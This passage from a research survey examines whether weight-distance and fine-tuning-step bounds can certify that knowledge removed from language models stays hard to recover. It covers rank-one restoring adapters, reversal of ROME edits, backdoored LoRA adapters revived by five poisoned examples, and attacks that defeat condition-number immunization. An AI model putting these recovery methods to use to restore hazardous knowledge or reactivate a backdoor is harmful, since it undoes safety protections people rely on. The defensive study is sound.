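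Let $W$ be the original layer, $W'$ the edited layer that the developer releases, and $E$ whatever the attacker adds to $W'$. Take the $d$ leading singular vectors of $W'$, with gap $g=\sigma_d(W')-\sigma_{d+1}(W')$, and suppose that $E$ turns the left or right singular subspace until its largest principal angle is $\theta$. Wedin's theorem and Weyl's inequality together give $\sin\theta\le\|E\|/(g-\|E\|)$ whenever $\|E\|<g$. Solving for $\|E\|$ gives the reversed bound:

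$$\|E\|\ \ge\ \frac{g\sin\theta}{1+\sin\theta}.$$

The inequality also holds if $\|E\|$ is at least $g$. Its right-hand side is close to $g\sin\theta$ for small angles and equals $g/2$ at 90°. When the matrix and the change are both symmetric, the theorem of Yu and colleagues gives $\|E\|_F\ge\tfrac g2\|\sin\Phi\|_F$, which is stronger when many directions turn at once. If 16 directions each turn by 90°, the Frobenius norm of the change must be at least $2g$.

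The developer can compute $g$ before release. But the inequality is only about matrices, so it certifies the edit only if every change that recovers the removed knowledge turns the chosen subspace by at least $\theta$. Neither Davis–Kahan nor Wedin establishes this condition. Whether it holds depends on how the layer stores the knowledge.

### A layer as a memory

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) treats certain weight matrices in a language model as linear associative memories, an idea from the 1970s. Each matrix $W$ maps a key $k$, which might represent the subject of a sentence, to a value $v$, which carries what the model retrieves about that subject. The layer stores the fact if $Wk$ is close to $v$.

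In this picture, a developer removes a fact by making $W'k$ far from $v$, and an attacker succeeds by bringing $(W'+E)k$ back to within some tolerance $\epsilon$ of $v$. The change must then move the output for $k$ by at least $\|W'k-v\|-\epsilon$. Since $\|Ek\|\le\|E\|\,\|k\|$,

$$\|E\|\ \ge\ \frac{\|W'k-v\|-\epsilon}{\|k\|}.$$

Some changes are exactly this small. Write $r=v-W'k$ for the missing output and assume that its length exceeds $\epsilon$. Then

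$$E=\Bigl(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\|r\|}\Bigr)\frac{r\,k^\top}{\|k\|^2}$$

moves the output straight toward $v$ and stops at distance $\epsilon$. This matrix has rank one, so its operator and Frobenius norms are equal and the bound is exact in both. An attacker with a rank-one adapter can therefore make the smallest possible change.

The direct bound doesn't depend on a spectral gap or an angle between subspaces. Because an attacker can attain it, no correct lower bound for the same definition of success can be larger, including one derived from subspace rotation. For a single fact whose key and value the developer knows, the classical theorems can at best match the direct bound, which takes two lines of algebra to derive. They could still be useful if the developer can't list the keys and values but has another reason to think the skill needs a particular subspace.

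Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive the same kind of minimum for one layer inside a larger network and test it on a small classifier. To test the last layer, which is purely linear, they retrained only that layer to change the predicted class of one input, penalizing the size of the weight change. The formula gives a minimum weight change of 0.105. Under three penalties of increasing strength, retraining changed the weights by 0.406, 0.112 and 0.091. Only the first two changes flipped the class.

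### The cost of leaving other facts alone

The smallest change has side effects. It shifts the output for another key $k_2$ by $r(k^\top k_2)/\|k\|^2$ (for $\epsilon=0$), so it disturbs every fact whose key overlaps with $k$. The editing method in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, called ROME, uses a different rank-one change to reduce this damage:

$$E=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top C^{-1}k},\qquad C=KK^\top,$$

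where the columns of $K$ are keys already in the memory. In practice, ROME estimates $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change is never smaller than $\|r\|/\|k\|$, and the two are equal only if $k$ is an eigenvector of $C$.

Suppose the attacker has to leave a particular set of other outputs unchanged. Then $E$ must send their keys to zero, so only $k_\perp$, the part of $k$ perpendicular to all those keys, can contribute to $Ek$. The smallest change that fully restores the fact then has norm $\|r\|/\|k_\perp\|$. If $k$ makes an angle of 30° with the span of the other keys, this is twice the unconstrained minimum.

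A certificate can therefore be larger under the standard of Zloczower and colleagues, where an attack counts only if the model keeps its general capability. But the developer's edit also has to act through $k_\perp$ if it is to remove the fact without changing those other outputs, so it has to be larger too.

### Many facts at once

Let the columns of $K$ be the keys of $n$ removed facts, and let the columns of $V$ be their correct values. The missing outputs are then the columns of $R=V-W'K$. To restore all the facts exactly, the attacker needs $EK=R$. Evans and Tanner show that the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm is $E=RK^\dagger$, where $K^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $K$. Any other solution adds a nonzero matrix $Q$ with $QK=0$. Adding $Q$ increases the norm because $Q$ is perpendicular to $RK^\dagger$ when both are treated as vectors of their entries.

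Let $s_i$ be the nonzero singular values of $K$ and $q_i$ its right singular vectors, each of which is a weighted combination of the $n$ facts. Then

$$\|RK^\dagger\|_F^2=\sum_i\frac{\|Rq_i\|^2}{s_i^2}.$$

A small $s_i$ means a certain combination of the keys nearly cancels. If the missing outputs don't nearly cancel in the same combination, the layer has to produce a large difference in output from a small difference in input, which requires large weights.

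If two keys of length 1 are 10° apart, the singular values of $K$ are 1.41 and 0.123. The attacker can move both outputs by the same unit vector with a change of norm 1.004, barely more than for one fact. Moving them by a unit vector in opposite directions takes a change of norm 11.5.

The smallest change has rank at most the number of facts and at most the rank of $K$, so an adapter of that rank can make the change.

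An exact solution exists only if the missing outputs cancel whenever the keys do, and a real memory may not be exact to begin with. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) models a layer as the matrix with the smallest total squared recall error over all its facts, and that error need not be zero. So a realistic definition of success has to allow some error. Suppose the attacker may leave an error matrix $(W'+E)K-V$ of operator norm at most $\epsilon$. Applying the single-fact argument to a combination of facts then gives

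$$\|E\|\ge\frac{\|Rq\|-\epsilon}{\|Kq\|}\qquad\text{for every unit vector }q\text{ with }Kq\ne0.$$

With $\epsilon=0.3$, two opposite facts whose keys are 10° apart still need a change of about 9.0. A combination whose missing output is smaller than $\epsilon$ adds nothing to the bound, however small its singular value, so tiny singular values in the key matrix aren't enough to give a developer a large certificate.

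### The ceiling set by the edit

Subtracting the edit, $E=W-W'$, restores the original layer, so, as the first section explained, no weight-change certificate can exceed the edit's size. This holds in every norm. For example, if the original layer stored both of the opposite facts above exactly, the edit that removed them must have had a norm of at least 11.5.

An attacker with a rank-$r$ adapter can completely undo a rank-$r$ edit, because subtracting the edit is also a rank-$r$ change. Restricting the attacker to a smaller rank $s$ may not help much. The best rank-$s$ approximation to the edit leaves a remainder whose operator norm is the edit's $(s+1)$-th singular value. For example, if an edit has singular values 3, 0.2 and 0.1, a rank-one adapter can bring the layer's output for every key of length 1 to within 0.2 of its value before the edit.

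*SoK* (2026), a survey of methods for making models forget, contains a probabilistic certificate in terms of weight distance. It shifts the released weights by any vector of length at most $\eta$, adds Gaussian noise, and bounds the resulting model's performance on the target data with probability at least $q$. Once $\eta$ reaches the size of the edit, one of the permitted shifts leads back to the original weights. The performance bound then has to hold for noisy copies of the unedited model, so it can be low only if the noise alone would destroy the skill. (Since the guarantee is about random draws, it also doesn't cover every individual point an attacker might choose.)

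A developer can raise the ceiling by making a larger edit, such as one that maps the removed key to a large vector in the wrong direction instead of to zero. But retained inputs usually overlap at least slightly with the removed key's direction, and a larger edit does more damage to those that do.

### A worked example

Let the original layer be $\mathrm{diag}(10,3,1)$, and suppose the fact to remove has key $(0,1,0)$ and value $(0,3,0)$. The developer deletes this fact and releases $\mathrm{diag}(10,0,1)$. The edit has rank one and size 3.

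The two leading singular vectors of the original matrix were $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$. After the edit they are $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, and the gap between the second and third singular values is $1-0=1$. For the removed direction $(0,1,0)$ to re-enter the top two, the leading plane has to turn until one principal angle is 90°. By the Yu–Wang–Samworth theorem for eigenvectors, a symmetric change that does this must have a Frobenius norm of at least 0.5. The reversed bound gives an operator norm of at least 0.5 for any such change, symmetric or not. A version of Wedin's theorem for matrices of exact rank in *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* gives the same operator norm bound, because the released matrix has rank two and its second singular value is 1.

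The Yu–Wang–Samworth theorem for singular vectors also covers any change, but it certifies only about 0.025 because its bound depends on the largest singular value, which is 10.

What is the true minimum? Write $e_2$ for the removed direction and let $w$ be the third right singular vector of the changed matrix. If $e_2$ is in the new leading plane, $w$ is perpendicular to it, so the released matrix stretches $w$ by a factor of at least 1. The changed matrix can't stretch $w$ by more than it stretches $e_2$. Since $W'e_2=0$,

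$$\|Ee_2\|\ \ge\ \|(W'+E)w\|\ \ge\ 1-\|Ew\|.$$

The lengths $\|Ee_2\|$ and $\|Ew\|$ must therefore add up to at least 1. Since $\|E\|_F$ is at least the square root of the sum of their squares, it is at least $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$. Adding $\mathrm{diag}(0,0.5,-0.5)$, which has exactly this Frobenius norm, produces a tie, $\mathrm{diag}(10,0.5,0.5)$. Any slightly larger change in the same direction puts $e_2$ in second place. The reversed bound is exact in operator norm, where the change that produces the tie has size 0.5, but it is too low by a factor of $\sqrt2$ in Frobenius norm.

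But this change doesn't restore the fact. It sends the key to about $(0,0.5,0)$, still 2.5 away from the correct value, and it halves the output for $(0,0,1)$, which the developer wanted to keep. The direct bound implies that the attacker needs a change of size at least 2.7 to bring the key's output to within 0.3 of $(0,3,0)$.

| Outcome, starting from diag(10, 0, 1) | Frobenius norm of the change |
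|---|---|
| Removed direction re-enters the top two: Yu–Wang–Samworth bound, singular vectors | at least 0.025 |
| The same: Yu–Wang–Samworth bound, eigenvectors (symmetric changes) | at least 0.5 |
| The same: reversed Wedin bound | at least 0.5 |
| The same: cheapest actual change | just over 0.71 |
| Fact restored to within 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Edit undone | 3 |

The subspace bound is far below 2.7 because it is based on the gap of 1 between the singular values of the weakest retained direction and the removed one. That gap doesn't depend on how strong the removed direction was before the edit. If the original layer had been $\mathrm{diag}(10,300,1)$, the released matrix would be the same and the subspace bound would still be 0.5, but restoring the fact to within 0.3 would take a change of 299.7.

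Even in this example, recovery doesn't require turning the plane. An attacker could change the released matrix to $\mathrm{diag}(10,2.7,6)$, which restores the fact to within 0.3 and leaves $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$ as the two leading singular vectors. This change is larger than necessary, with a Frobenius norm of 5.7, and it doesn't violate the bound of 0.5. That bound is a correct certificate because the direct bound is larger, even though some successful attacks don't turn the plane.

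The developer could also have weakened the fact instead of deleting it, releasing $\mathrm{diag}(10,1.5,1)$. This matrix has the same singular vectors as the original, with their singular values in the same order. Restoring $\mathrm{diag}(10,3,1)$ rotates no singular subspace, so every principal angle is zero and the subspace theorems give only a lower bound of zero on the size of the change. The direct bound still gives a minimum change of 1.2 for restoring the fact to within 0.3, and undoing the edit completely takes a change of 1.5.

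The toy layer in the first section is another such case. A subspace bound helps only when the edit has changed the leading directions, and even then it guarantees less than the direct bound if the developer knows the key and value.

### Distance is not difficulty

All these numbers measure how far the released weights are from weights that work, not how hard those weights are to find. For example, an attacker who has a copy of the unedited weights, perhaps from an earlier release, can undo an edit of any size with one subtraction. Converting distance into a number of fine-tuning updates takes further assumptions, which the next section examines.

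An attacker without such a copy may still be able to infer much of what is missing from the released matrix. The matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,0,1)$ sends exactly one input direction to zero, and exactly one output direction is absent from its outputs. If the attacker suspects that the developer deleted one singular component, those two directions identify it except for its singular value, 3, and its sign.

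Other edits reveal less to an attacker. Suppose the developer removes an output direction $u$ from a square, invertible layer by releasing $(I-uu^\top)W$. The attacker can find $u$, because it is the only output direction the layer no longer produces. But the attacker also needs the missing part, $u^\top W$, which has one entry per layer input, and has to get it from data or another source. Both kinds of edit have rank one and could have the same norm.

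Some experiments have reversed edits using only the edited weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied edits that implant a false or updated fact, mostly with ROME. They reasoned that an implanted fact has to be unusually strong in the matrix, so it should appear among the components with the largest singular values. In GPT2-XL, the top component was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the edit was spread over several leading components.

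Youssef and colleagues then deleted the leading components and checked whether the model's next word matched its answer from before the edit. They didn't use the original weights or any information about the edited fact. With the best number of deleted components for each model, the deletion restored the original answer for 94.5% of edits in GPT2-XL, about 80% in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 62.9% in Qwen2.5-7B.

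Deleting whole components also removes other edits that someone may want to keep. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead identifies which facts to reverse, then shrinks individual entries of the leading singular vectors. In one test on GPT2-XL with ROME edits, the model kept its edited answers for only 21% of the facts meant to stay edited when the leading components were deleted, compared with 74% under the selective method.

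These success rates don't carry over directly to edits that remove knowledge. An implanted fact adds something to the matrix, and the attacker only has to find it and take it out. A removal can leave a gap in the matrix without leaving the knowledge itself. But Rosati and colleagues argue that the absence of the knowledge doesn't guarantee slow relearning, because it doesn't determine how the weights respond to new training data.

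### Davis–Kahan and projection edits of adapters

A study from November 2026 applies Davis–Kahan to edits of a closely related kind. Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, examine low-rank adapters that contain a backdoor, meaning that a trigger phrase in the prompt makes the model produce a harmful output. The defender edits the adapter $BA$ by projecting a direction out of $B$:

$$B'=(I-uu^\top)B.$$

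The defender chooses $u$ by comparing the adapter's outputs for prompts with and without an added phrase and taking the leading direction of the differences. This works even if the added phrase is a harmless "thank you" and the defender doesn't know the trigger.

Fu and Gao use Davis–Kahan to explain why. They bound the angle between $u$ and $u_1$, the leading left singular vector of $B$:

$$\sin\angle(u,u_1)\le\frac{\sigma_1\sigma_2\|\Sigma_a\|}{\sigma_1^2\kappa_1-\sigma_2^2\kappa_\perp}.$$

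Here $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two largest singular values of $B$, and $\Sigma_a$ is the covariance of the differences after they pass through $A$. Their variance along the leading right singular vector of $B$ is $\kappa_1$, and their largest variance along any other right singular vector is $\kappa_\perp$. The bound concerns how well the defender's probe finds the adapter's dominant direction, not how much effort it takes to bring the backdoor back.

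It is also a weak bound for these adapters. Since $\kappa_1$ can't exceed $\|\Sigma_a\|$, the right-hand side is never below $\sigma_2/\sigma_1$. The median of this ratio in the main experiment was 0.67, and at that ratio the theorem can't guarantee a cosine above 0.74. The measured median was 0.92. (The printed proof also bounds the norm of a matrix block by its largest diagonal entry, which isn't valid in general. Defining $\kappa_\perp$ as the largest variance along any direction perpendicular to the leading one repairs that step.)

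The projection suppressed the backdoor well on most of the models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, it reduced the rate at which triggered prompts produced the harmful output from 60.4% to zero. But when Fu and Gao fine-tuned the edited model on five poisoned examples, the rate on held-out prompts reached 100% after one pass through the data. The base model, which had never contained the backdoor, was still at zero after one pass and reached 100% after two. The edited model therefore learned the backdoor faster than the base model did, but even a perfect removal would have delayed recovery by only one more pass.

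The ceiling argument also applies to this edit. The adapter's total Frobenius norm across all layers was 4.38 before the projection and 3.46 after it. The part that the projection removes is orthogonal to the part that remains, so the edit has norm $\sqrt{4.38^2-3.46^2}\approx2.7$. No weight-change certificate for the projected adapter can exceed this norm, regardless of the angle Davis–Kahan gives.

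Repeated projections on both the input and output sides did slow the backdoor's return. After six rounds, 12% of the original difference between triggered and untriggered outputs remained, and the backdoor's success rate was zero after one pass of fine-tuning. The adapter's norm had also fallen, to 1.38, so Fu and Gao ran controls to find out whether the smaller difference or the smaller norm mattered. They added random noise to the poisoned adapter until its norm matched the 10.09 of a harmless adapter they had trained. After one pass, the backdoor's success rate was 100% with the noisy poisoned adapter and zero with the harmless one. Randomly rotating the poisoned adapter's output directions, which keeps its norm at 4.38, also reduced the rate to zero.

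The harmless adapter resisted the backdoor for longer than the base model did, and the backdoor's success rate after two passes was 41.7%. Fu and Gao then randomly rotated the adapter's output directions, which preserved its norm and all 1,344 singular values, and the rate after two passes rose to 100%. (These rates come from 12 test prompts, but a larger test with 50 prompts and three random seeds gave 42.0% for the unrotated adapter.) A certificate computed only from an adapter's singular values would be the same for both versions, so it could guarantee no more than the recovery time of the less resistant one.

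## How does a limit on weight change become a limit on fine-tuning steps?

A lower bound on distance becomes a lower bound on the number of updates once something limits how far one update can move the weights. Suppose every successful attack must move the weights by at least $D$, and the attacker uses gradient descent, $\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta_tg_t$, where $\theta_0$ now stands for the released weights and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss. If no step size $\eta_t$ exceeds $\eta$ and no gradient is longer than $G$, then after $T$ updates

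$$D\le\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|\le\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\|g_t\|\le T\eta G,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad T\ge\frac{D}{\eta G}.$$

This argument works for any loss and any network. The bound is exact only if every step has the maximum length and points in the same direction. In the toy layer of the first section, the attacker has to cover a distance of 4.5, and the gradient has length 5 at release and shrinks after that. The bound is 90 updates for $\eta=0.01$, 9 for $\eta=0.1$ and 1 for $\eta=1$, while recovery actually takes 230, 22 and 1 updates.

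The bound depends on the product $\eta G$, and the attacker controls both factors. $G$ isn't a fixed property of the released model, because multiplying the loss by ten makes every gradient ten times as long, which has the same effect as multiplying the step size by ten.

### Adam moves each weight by about the step size

Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a close variant, for which the gradient's length hardly matters. As Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, describe it, the optimizer keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square. It moves the weight by $\eta$ times the first average divided by the square root of the second. Rescaling the loss changes both parts of the fraction equally, so it cancels. The fraction is usually between $-1$ and 1, so each weight moves by at most about $\eta$, and a layer with $N$ weights moves by at most about $\eta\sqrt N$ in Frobenius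 norm. Hence

$$T\gtrsim\frac{D}{\eta\sqrt N}.$$

A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has $\sqrt N=4{,}096$. If the attacker has to cover $D=2.7$, the distance from the previous section's worked example, the bound is 66 updates at $\eta=0.00001$ and 7 at $\eta=0.0001$.

Adam can move a weight by more than $\eta$ in one update. Kingma and Ba give a worst case of roughly $3.16\eta$ at Adam's default settings, for a weight whose gradient was zero at every earlier update. The step can reach $7.3\eta$ if the gradient stays near zero for thousands of updates and then grows by about 11% per update. Steps this large can't occur early in a run, because Adam corrects both of its running averages for having started at zero. Even if every weight took the largest possible step at every update, the attacker would need about 52 updates at $\eta=0.00001$, instead of 66.

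The bound also depends on how the required change is spread over the weights. *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam–SGD Gap* (2026) describes a family of optimizers whose updates have length at most $\eta$ in a chosen norm, so $T\ge D/\eta$ with $D$ measured in that norm. Adam is close to the member of this family whose norm is the largest absolute entry. A change of Frobenius norm 2.7 spread evenly over 16.8 million weights alters each weight by 0.00066, which takes 66 updates of 0.00001. If the whole change had to be in a single weight, the bound would be 270,000 updates. A defender could claim the larger bound only after proving that no spread-out change restores the knowledge.

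### The attacker's step size carries the guarantee

The attacker can choose $\eta=0.001$, where the bound guarantees only that the attack needs at least one update. Kingma and Ba use the same arithmetic to help training reach good weights. Since $\eta$ limits each step, they suggest estimating the distance to those weights and picking an $\eta$ that can cover it in the desired number of iterations. An attacker could do this with the distance in a published certificate.

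Large steps can fail by overshooting, which raises the loss, or by ruining the model. But a certificate that relies on these failures has to prove that every step size above some limit fails, and a minimum distance does not help prove this.

In practice, a larger step size often makes relearning much faster. In their study of convergence-rate control, Rosati and colleagues measured how many fine-tuning updates edited versions of Llama-3.1-8B needed to answer 60% of a set of hazardous biology questions correctly. A model edited with the ELM method needed 120 updates at a step size of 0.000001 and 23 at 0.00001. A model edited with the TAR method still answered only 31% correctly when the run at the smaller step size ended after 510 updates, but it reached 60% in 66 updates at the larger one.

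Step size and training time can also substitute for each other. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, propose a defense called BECON and test it on Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning low-rank adapters on harmful instructions. At a step size of 0.00001, a moderation model flagged 1% of answers to malicious prompts as harmful after 5 passes through the data, 27% after 20 and 50% after 50. With only 5 passes, the share was 34% at a step size of 0.00005 and 48% at 0.0001. So making the step size five times larger raised the share of harmful answers about as much as training for 20 passes instead of 5, and making it ten times larger raised it about as much as training for 50. The match is rougher for RepNoise, an older defense in the same test, which scored 43% after 50 passes at 0.00001 and 55% after 5 passes at 0.0001.

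### Recovery one direction at a time

The distance bound ignores how the loss guides the attacker. For a single linear layer, one can calculate the whole course of relearning. Let $W_*$ be a matrix that produces the desired outputs, and let the loss be half the average squared distance between $W_tx$ and $W_*x$ over the attacker's inputs $x$. With $C$ the average of $xx^\top$, the gradient is $(W_t-W_*)C$, so plain gradient descent gives

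$$W_{t+1}-W_*=(W_t-W_*)(I-\eta C).$$

Take an eigenvector of $C$ with eigenvalue $\sigma^2$, which is the variance of the inputs along that direction (measured from zero). Each update multiplies the remaining error along it by $1-\eta\sigma^2$. After $T$ updates, the recovered share is

$$1-(1-\eta\sigma^2)^T\approx1-e^{-\eta\sigma^2T},$$

where the approximation is good if $\eta\sigma^2$ is small.

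Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derive the same form, $1-e^{-c\sigma^2T}$ for a positive constant $c$, for a language model's internal representations. They work in the linearized regime, which approximates a network's outputs as changing linearly with its weights during fine-tuning. In general, how fast the outputs change in this regime depends on the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel, a matrix built from the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. They also assume that the attacker's data vary most in the same directions as the developer's editing data.

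With $c=0.1$, recovering 90% takes about 23 updates along a direction with $\sigma^2=1$, and about 2,300 along one with $\sigma^2=0.01$. This seems like a reason to place edits in low-variance directions, and we examine this idea in the next section.

If the attacker raises the step size a hundredfold, to $\eta=10$, the error in the high-variance direction grows, because each update multiplies it by $1-10=-9$. Plain gradient descent with a constant step size is stable only if the step size is below $2/\sigma_{\max}^2$, where $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest variance, here 1. With the best constant step size, about 1.98, recovering both directions takes 116 updates.

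The condition number, $\kappa$, is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, which is 100 here. When $\kappa$ is large, the attacker has to take small steps because of the steep directions, and those steps make slow progress along the flat ones.

### Preconditioning removes the difference

The slow direction is slow only for this kind of optimizer. Suppose the attacker multiplies each gradient by $C^{-1}$, which amounts to rescaling the inputs so that every direction has variance 1. Then

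$$W_{t+1}-W_*=(1-\eta)(W_t-W_*),$$

and the variances have disappeared from the formula. With $\eta=1$, recovery takes one update in every direction. This technique is called preconditioning. It needs only $C$, which the attacker can compute from the inputs to the layer.

Even plain gradient descent can avoid most of the delay if its step size varies. In the example, an update with $\eta=1$ removes all the error in the high-variance direction. A second update with $\eta=100$ then removes all the error in the low-variance direction. The second update would amplify any error remaining in the high-variance direction, but the first has already removed it.

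| Attack on directions with variances 1 and 0.01 | Updates to recover 90% of both |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent, step size 0.1 | about 2,300 |
| Plain gradient descent, best constant step size | 116 |
| Plain gradient descent, step size 1 and then 100 | 2 |
| Preconditioned gradient descent, step size 1 | 1 |

Real data vary by different amounts in thousands of directions, and errors in estimating the small variances limit how well rescaling works. A direction absent from the attacker's data has zero variance, so no rescaling can recover it. But this limit comes from the data, and applies however many updates the attacker makes.

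Kingma and Ba describe Adam as a preconditioner. It rescales individual weights, not arbitrary combinations of them. It divides by the square root of the average squared gradient, which they call more conservative than full rescaling. So Adam can remove part of the difference even if the attacker doesn't compute $C$.

### Three claims about the number of updates

Optimization theory contains many formulas for numbers of updates, and it is easy to read the wrong kind as a certificate.

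*T updates suffice.* Most convergence theorems are of this type. Rosati and colleagues consider losses whose gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and state that the number of updates $k$ needed to find a gradient no longer than $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$k\ge\frac{(L\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|)^2}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $\theta_*$ is a point at which the gradient is zero. Their appendix calls this a lower bound, but the proof shows that this many updates are enough. Fewer may do. Take a single weight at distance 1 from its best value, with loss $L\theta^2/2$. For $L=100$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a million updates. Gradient descent with step size $1/L$ gets there in one, however large $L$ is. Increasing $L$ worsens the guarantee that the attack will be fast, which is not the same as making the attack slow.

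For any method that uses only gradients, theorists can construct a convex function on which the method needs a number of updates proportional to $\sqrt{L/\epsilon}$ times the starting distance. This lower bound is why Rosati and colleagues can call Nesterov's accelerated method the best possible of its type. But the function is constructed to be hard, and the loss that an attacker faces on a particular released model may be much easier to minimize.

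*This model needs T updates.* Only a statement of this kind is a certificate, and it has to hold for every attack in the stated family. The recovery law can supply one for a linear layer because it is an equation and not an upper bound. If the attacker uses plain gradient descent with a constant step size below $2/\sigma_{\max}^2$, each update leaves at least a fraction $1-2/\kappa$ of the error along the lowest-variance direction (for $\kappa>2$). Recovering 90% along it therefore takes at least

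$$T\ge\frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-2/\kappa)}\approx1.15\,\kappa$$

updates, or 114 for $\kappa=100$. The two-update attack in the table doesn't contradict this certificate, because it isn't in the family.

The argument also assumes that the attacker keeps the step size within the stability limit. If the edit removed only the low-variance part and left no error in the high-variance direction, a single update with $\eta=100$ would restore that part. An initial error of 0.001 in the high-variance direction would grow to 0.099 in that update, and an attacker might well tolerate that.

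### Condition-number immunization

Some defenses try to make $\kappa$ large. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, study this in a linear setting, where they can prove what the training does. They call a model immunized if harmful fine-tuning is hard but other uses aren't.

The released model contains an invertible matrix $\theta$ that turns inputs into features. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and trains a linear map $w$ on top of it by gradient descent, minimizing $\|X_H\theta w-Y\|^2$, where the rows of $X_H$ are the harmful task's inputs. The matrix that governs the speed is the Hessian, which contains the loss's second derivatives. Up to a constant factor it equals

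$$H_H(\theta)=\theta^\top K_H\theta,\qquad K_H=X_H^\top X_H.$$

A second matrix, $H_P(\theta)=\theta^\top K_P\theta$, does the same for a harmless task. An immunized $\theta$ must give $H_H$ a much larger condition number than the raw inputs would, without increasing the condition number of $H_P$. It must also preserve the model's performance on the harmless task. Any invertible $\theta$ does this, because $w$ can compensate for $\theta$.

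To find such a $\theta$, Zheng and colleagues add two penalties to the developer's training objective. One is meant to raise the condition number of $H_H$ and the other to lower that of $H_P$. They prove that a small enough update on the first penalty always raises the harmful condition number, and a small enough update on the second always lowers the harmless one. Both results require that the relevant extreme singular value is unique and that each gradient is multiplied by the inverse of $K_H$ or $K_P$. The theorems cover each penalty separately, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantees may not hold when the developer applies both penalties together with the ordinary training loss.

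These theorems describe the developer's training, not the attack. The link to the attacker is a classical result that after $t$ updates, the squared distance to the best $w$ is at most $(1-1/\kappa)^t$ times its starting value. This gives a number of updates that is enough to get within a chosen distance of the best $w$.

Their formula for the singular values of $H_H$ also needs an extra condition. It takes the stretch that $\theta$ applies along each of its left singular vectors and combines it with the variance of the data along that vector. This is correct if those vectors are eigenvectors of $K_H$, but not in general. With $\theta=I$ and

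$$K_H=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},$$

for example, the standard axes are a valid choice of singular vectors, and the formula gives 2 and 2. The true values are 3 and 1.

Zheng and colleagues conclude from this formula that immunization depends on the angles between the main directions of the two datasets and fails if those directions align perfectly, but it can succeed even then. Suppose the harmful data has variances 4 and 1 along two axes, and the harmless data has variances 100 and 1 along the same axes. Shrinking the first axis by a factor of ten lowers the harmless condition number from 100 to 1 and raises the harmful one from 4 to 25. The developer is limited by the ratio of harmful to harmless variance, which is 0.04 along the first axis and 1 along the second. For any invertible $\theta$, the harmful condition number is at most the harmless one times the largest value of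 this ratio over all directions divided by the smallest, which is 25 here.

In their main linear experiment, Zheng and colleagues used a dataset of house prices with 79 input features. Predicting sale price served as the harmful task, and predicting lot size as the harmless one. The harmful condition number rose 19-fold and the harmless one fell 19-fold. Their summary score, which divides the first change by the second, was 356, so about half of it on a logarithmic scale comes from making the harmless task easier. Gradient descent was slower on the harmful task, even when the attacker chose the step size that lowered the loss most at each update. On handwritten digits, the score was 70, and the harmful condition number rose 6-fold.

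Zheng and colleagues also tried the method on two image classifiers, which their theorems do not cover. The harmful task was to recognize car models. The condition number rose 2.4-fold for ResNet18 and 7.9-fold for a vision transformer, and for both, the attacker's test accuracy rose more slowly than with the other methods tested. The method lowered ResNet18's accuracy on its original task from 68.2% to 62.4%, while the transformer's accuracy rose from 81.8% to 82.8%.

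In the linear setting, the protection disappears if the attacker can do more than run gradient descent on the released features. The attacker can multiply the features by $\theta^{-1}$ to recover the raw inputs, along with their original condition number. The attacker can also skip gradient descent and use zero updates, because minimizing a squared loss over a linear map is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. With 79 features, a computer finds that solution almost instantly.

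### Flat regions as a second ingredient

Nguyen and colleagues object to relying on the condition number alone. They call a large one "necessary but not sufficient" for slow convergence, since a slowly falling upper bound doesn't stop the weights from arriving early. Their own theorem bounds the attacker's remaining loss from both sides, for plain gradient descent on a strongly convex loss. The lower bound starts from the loss gap at release, shrunk a little at each update, and subtracts a term that grows with the step size and with the squared gradients along the attacker's path. (The printed sums leave out the gradient at the first update. Without it, the lower bound is false for a single update that reaches the minimum.)

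This is closer to a certificate because it bounds the loss from below. But the developer can't compute it before release, since it depends on gradients that arise only during the attacker's fine-tuning. A flat region around the released weights limits the early gradients but not the later ones.

BECON therefore trains the model to have small gradients on harmful data as well as a large condition number. In a test where 20% of a user's 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful, ordinary safety training left a harmful score of 23.9%. Adding the condition-number terms alone lowered it to 20.1%, the flatness term alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would hardly slow AdamW, the variant of Adam that Nguyen and colleagues used in the attacks on released models.

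A condition number measured at release may not stay the same during fine-tuning either. The Hessian is constant if the attacker trains only a linear map with a squared loss, but it changes if the attacker also trains the layers below. *Model Immunization by Trapping Harmful Finetuning* raises this problem and proposes training the model with an objective that accounts for several future updates, so that harmful fine-tuning gets stuck in a poor minimum.

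## Is an edit harder to undo in directions that fine-tuning rarely changes?

Plain gradient descent recovers low-variance directions slowly, and two defenses from 2026 try to use this. The developer finds the directions in which the model's internal signals vary most and keeps the edit out of them.

The internal signals are activations, the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each piece of text. Their principal components are perpendicular directions sorted by variance: the activations vary most along the first, and progressively less along the later ones. (They are the eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix.)

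### Where edits and relearning change the activations

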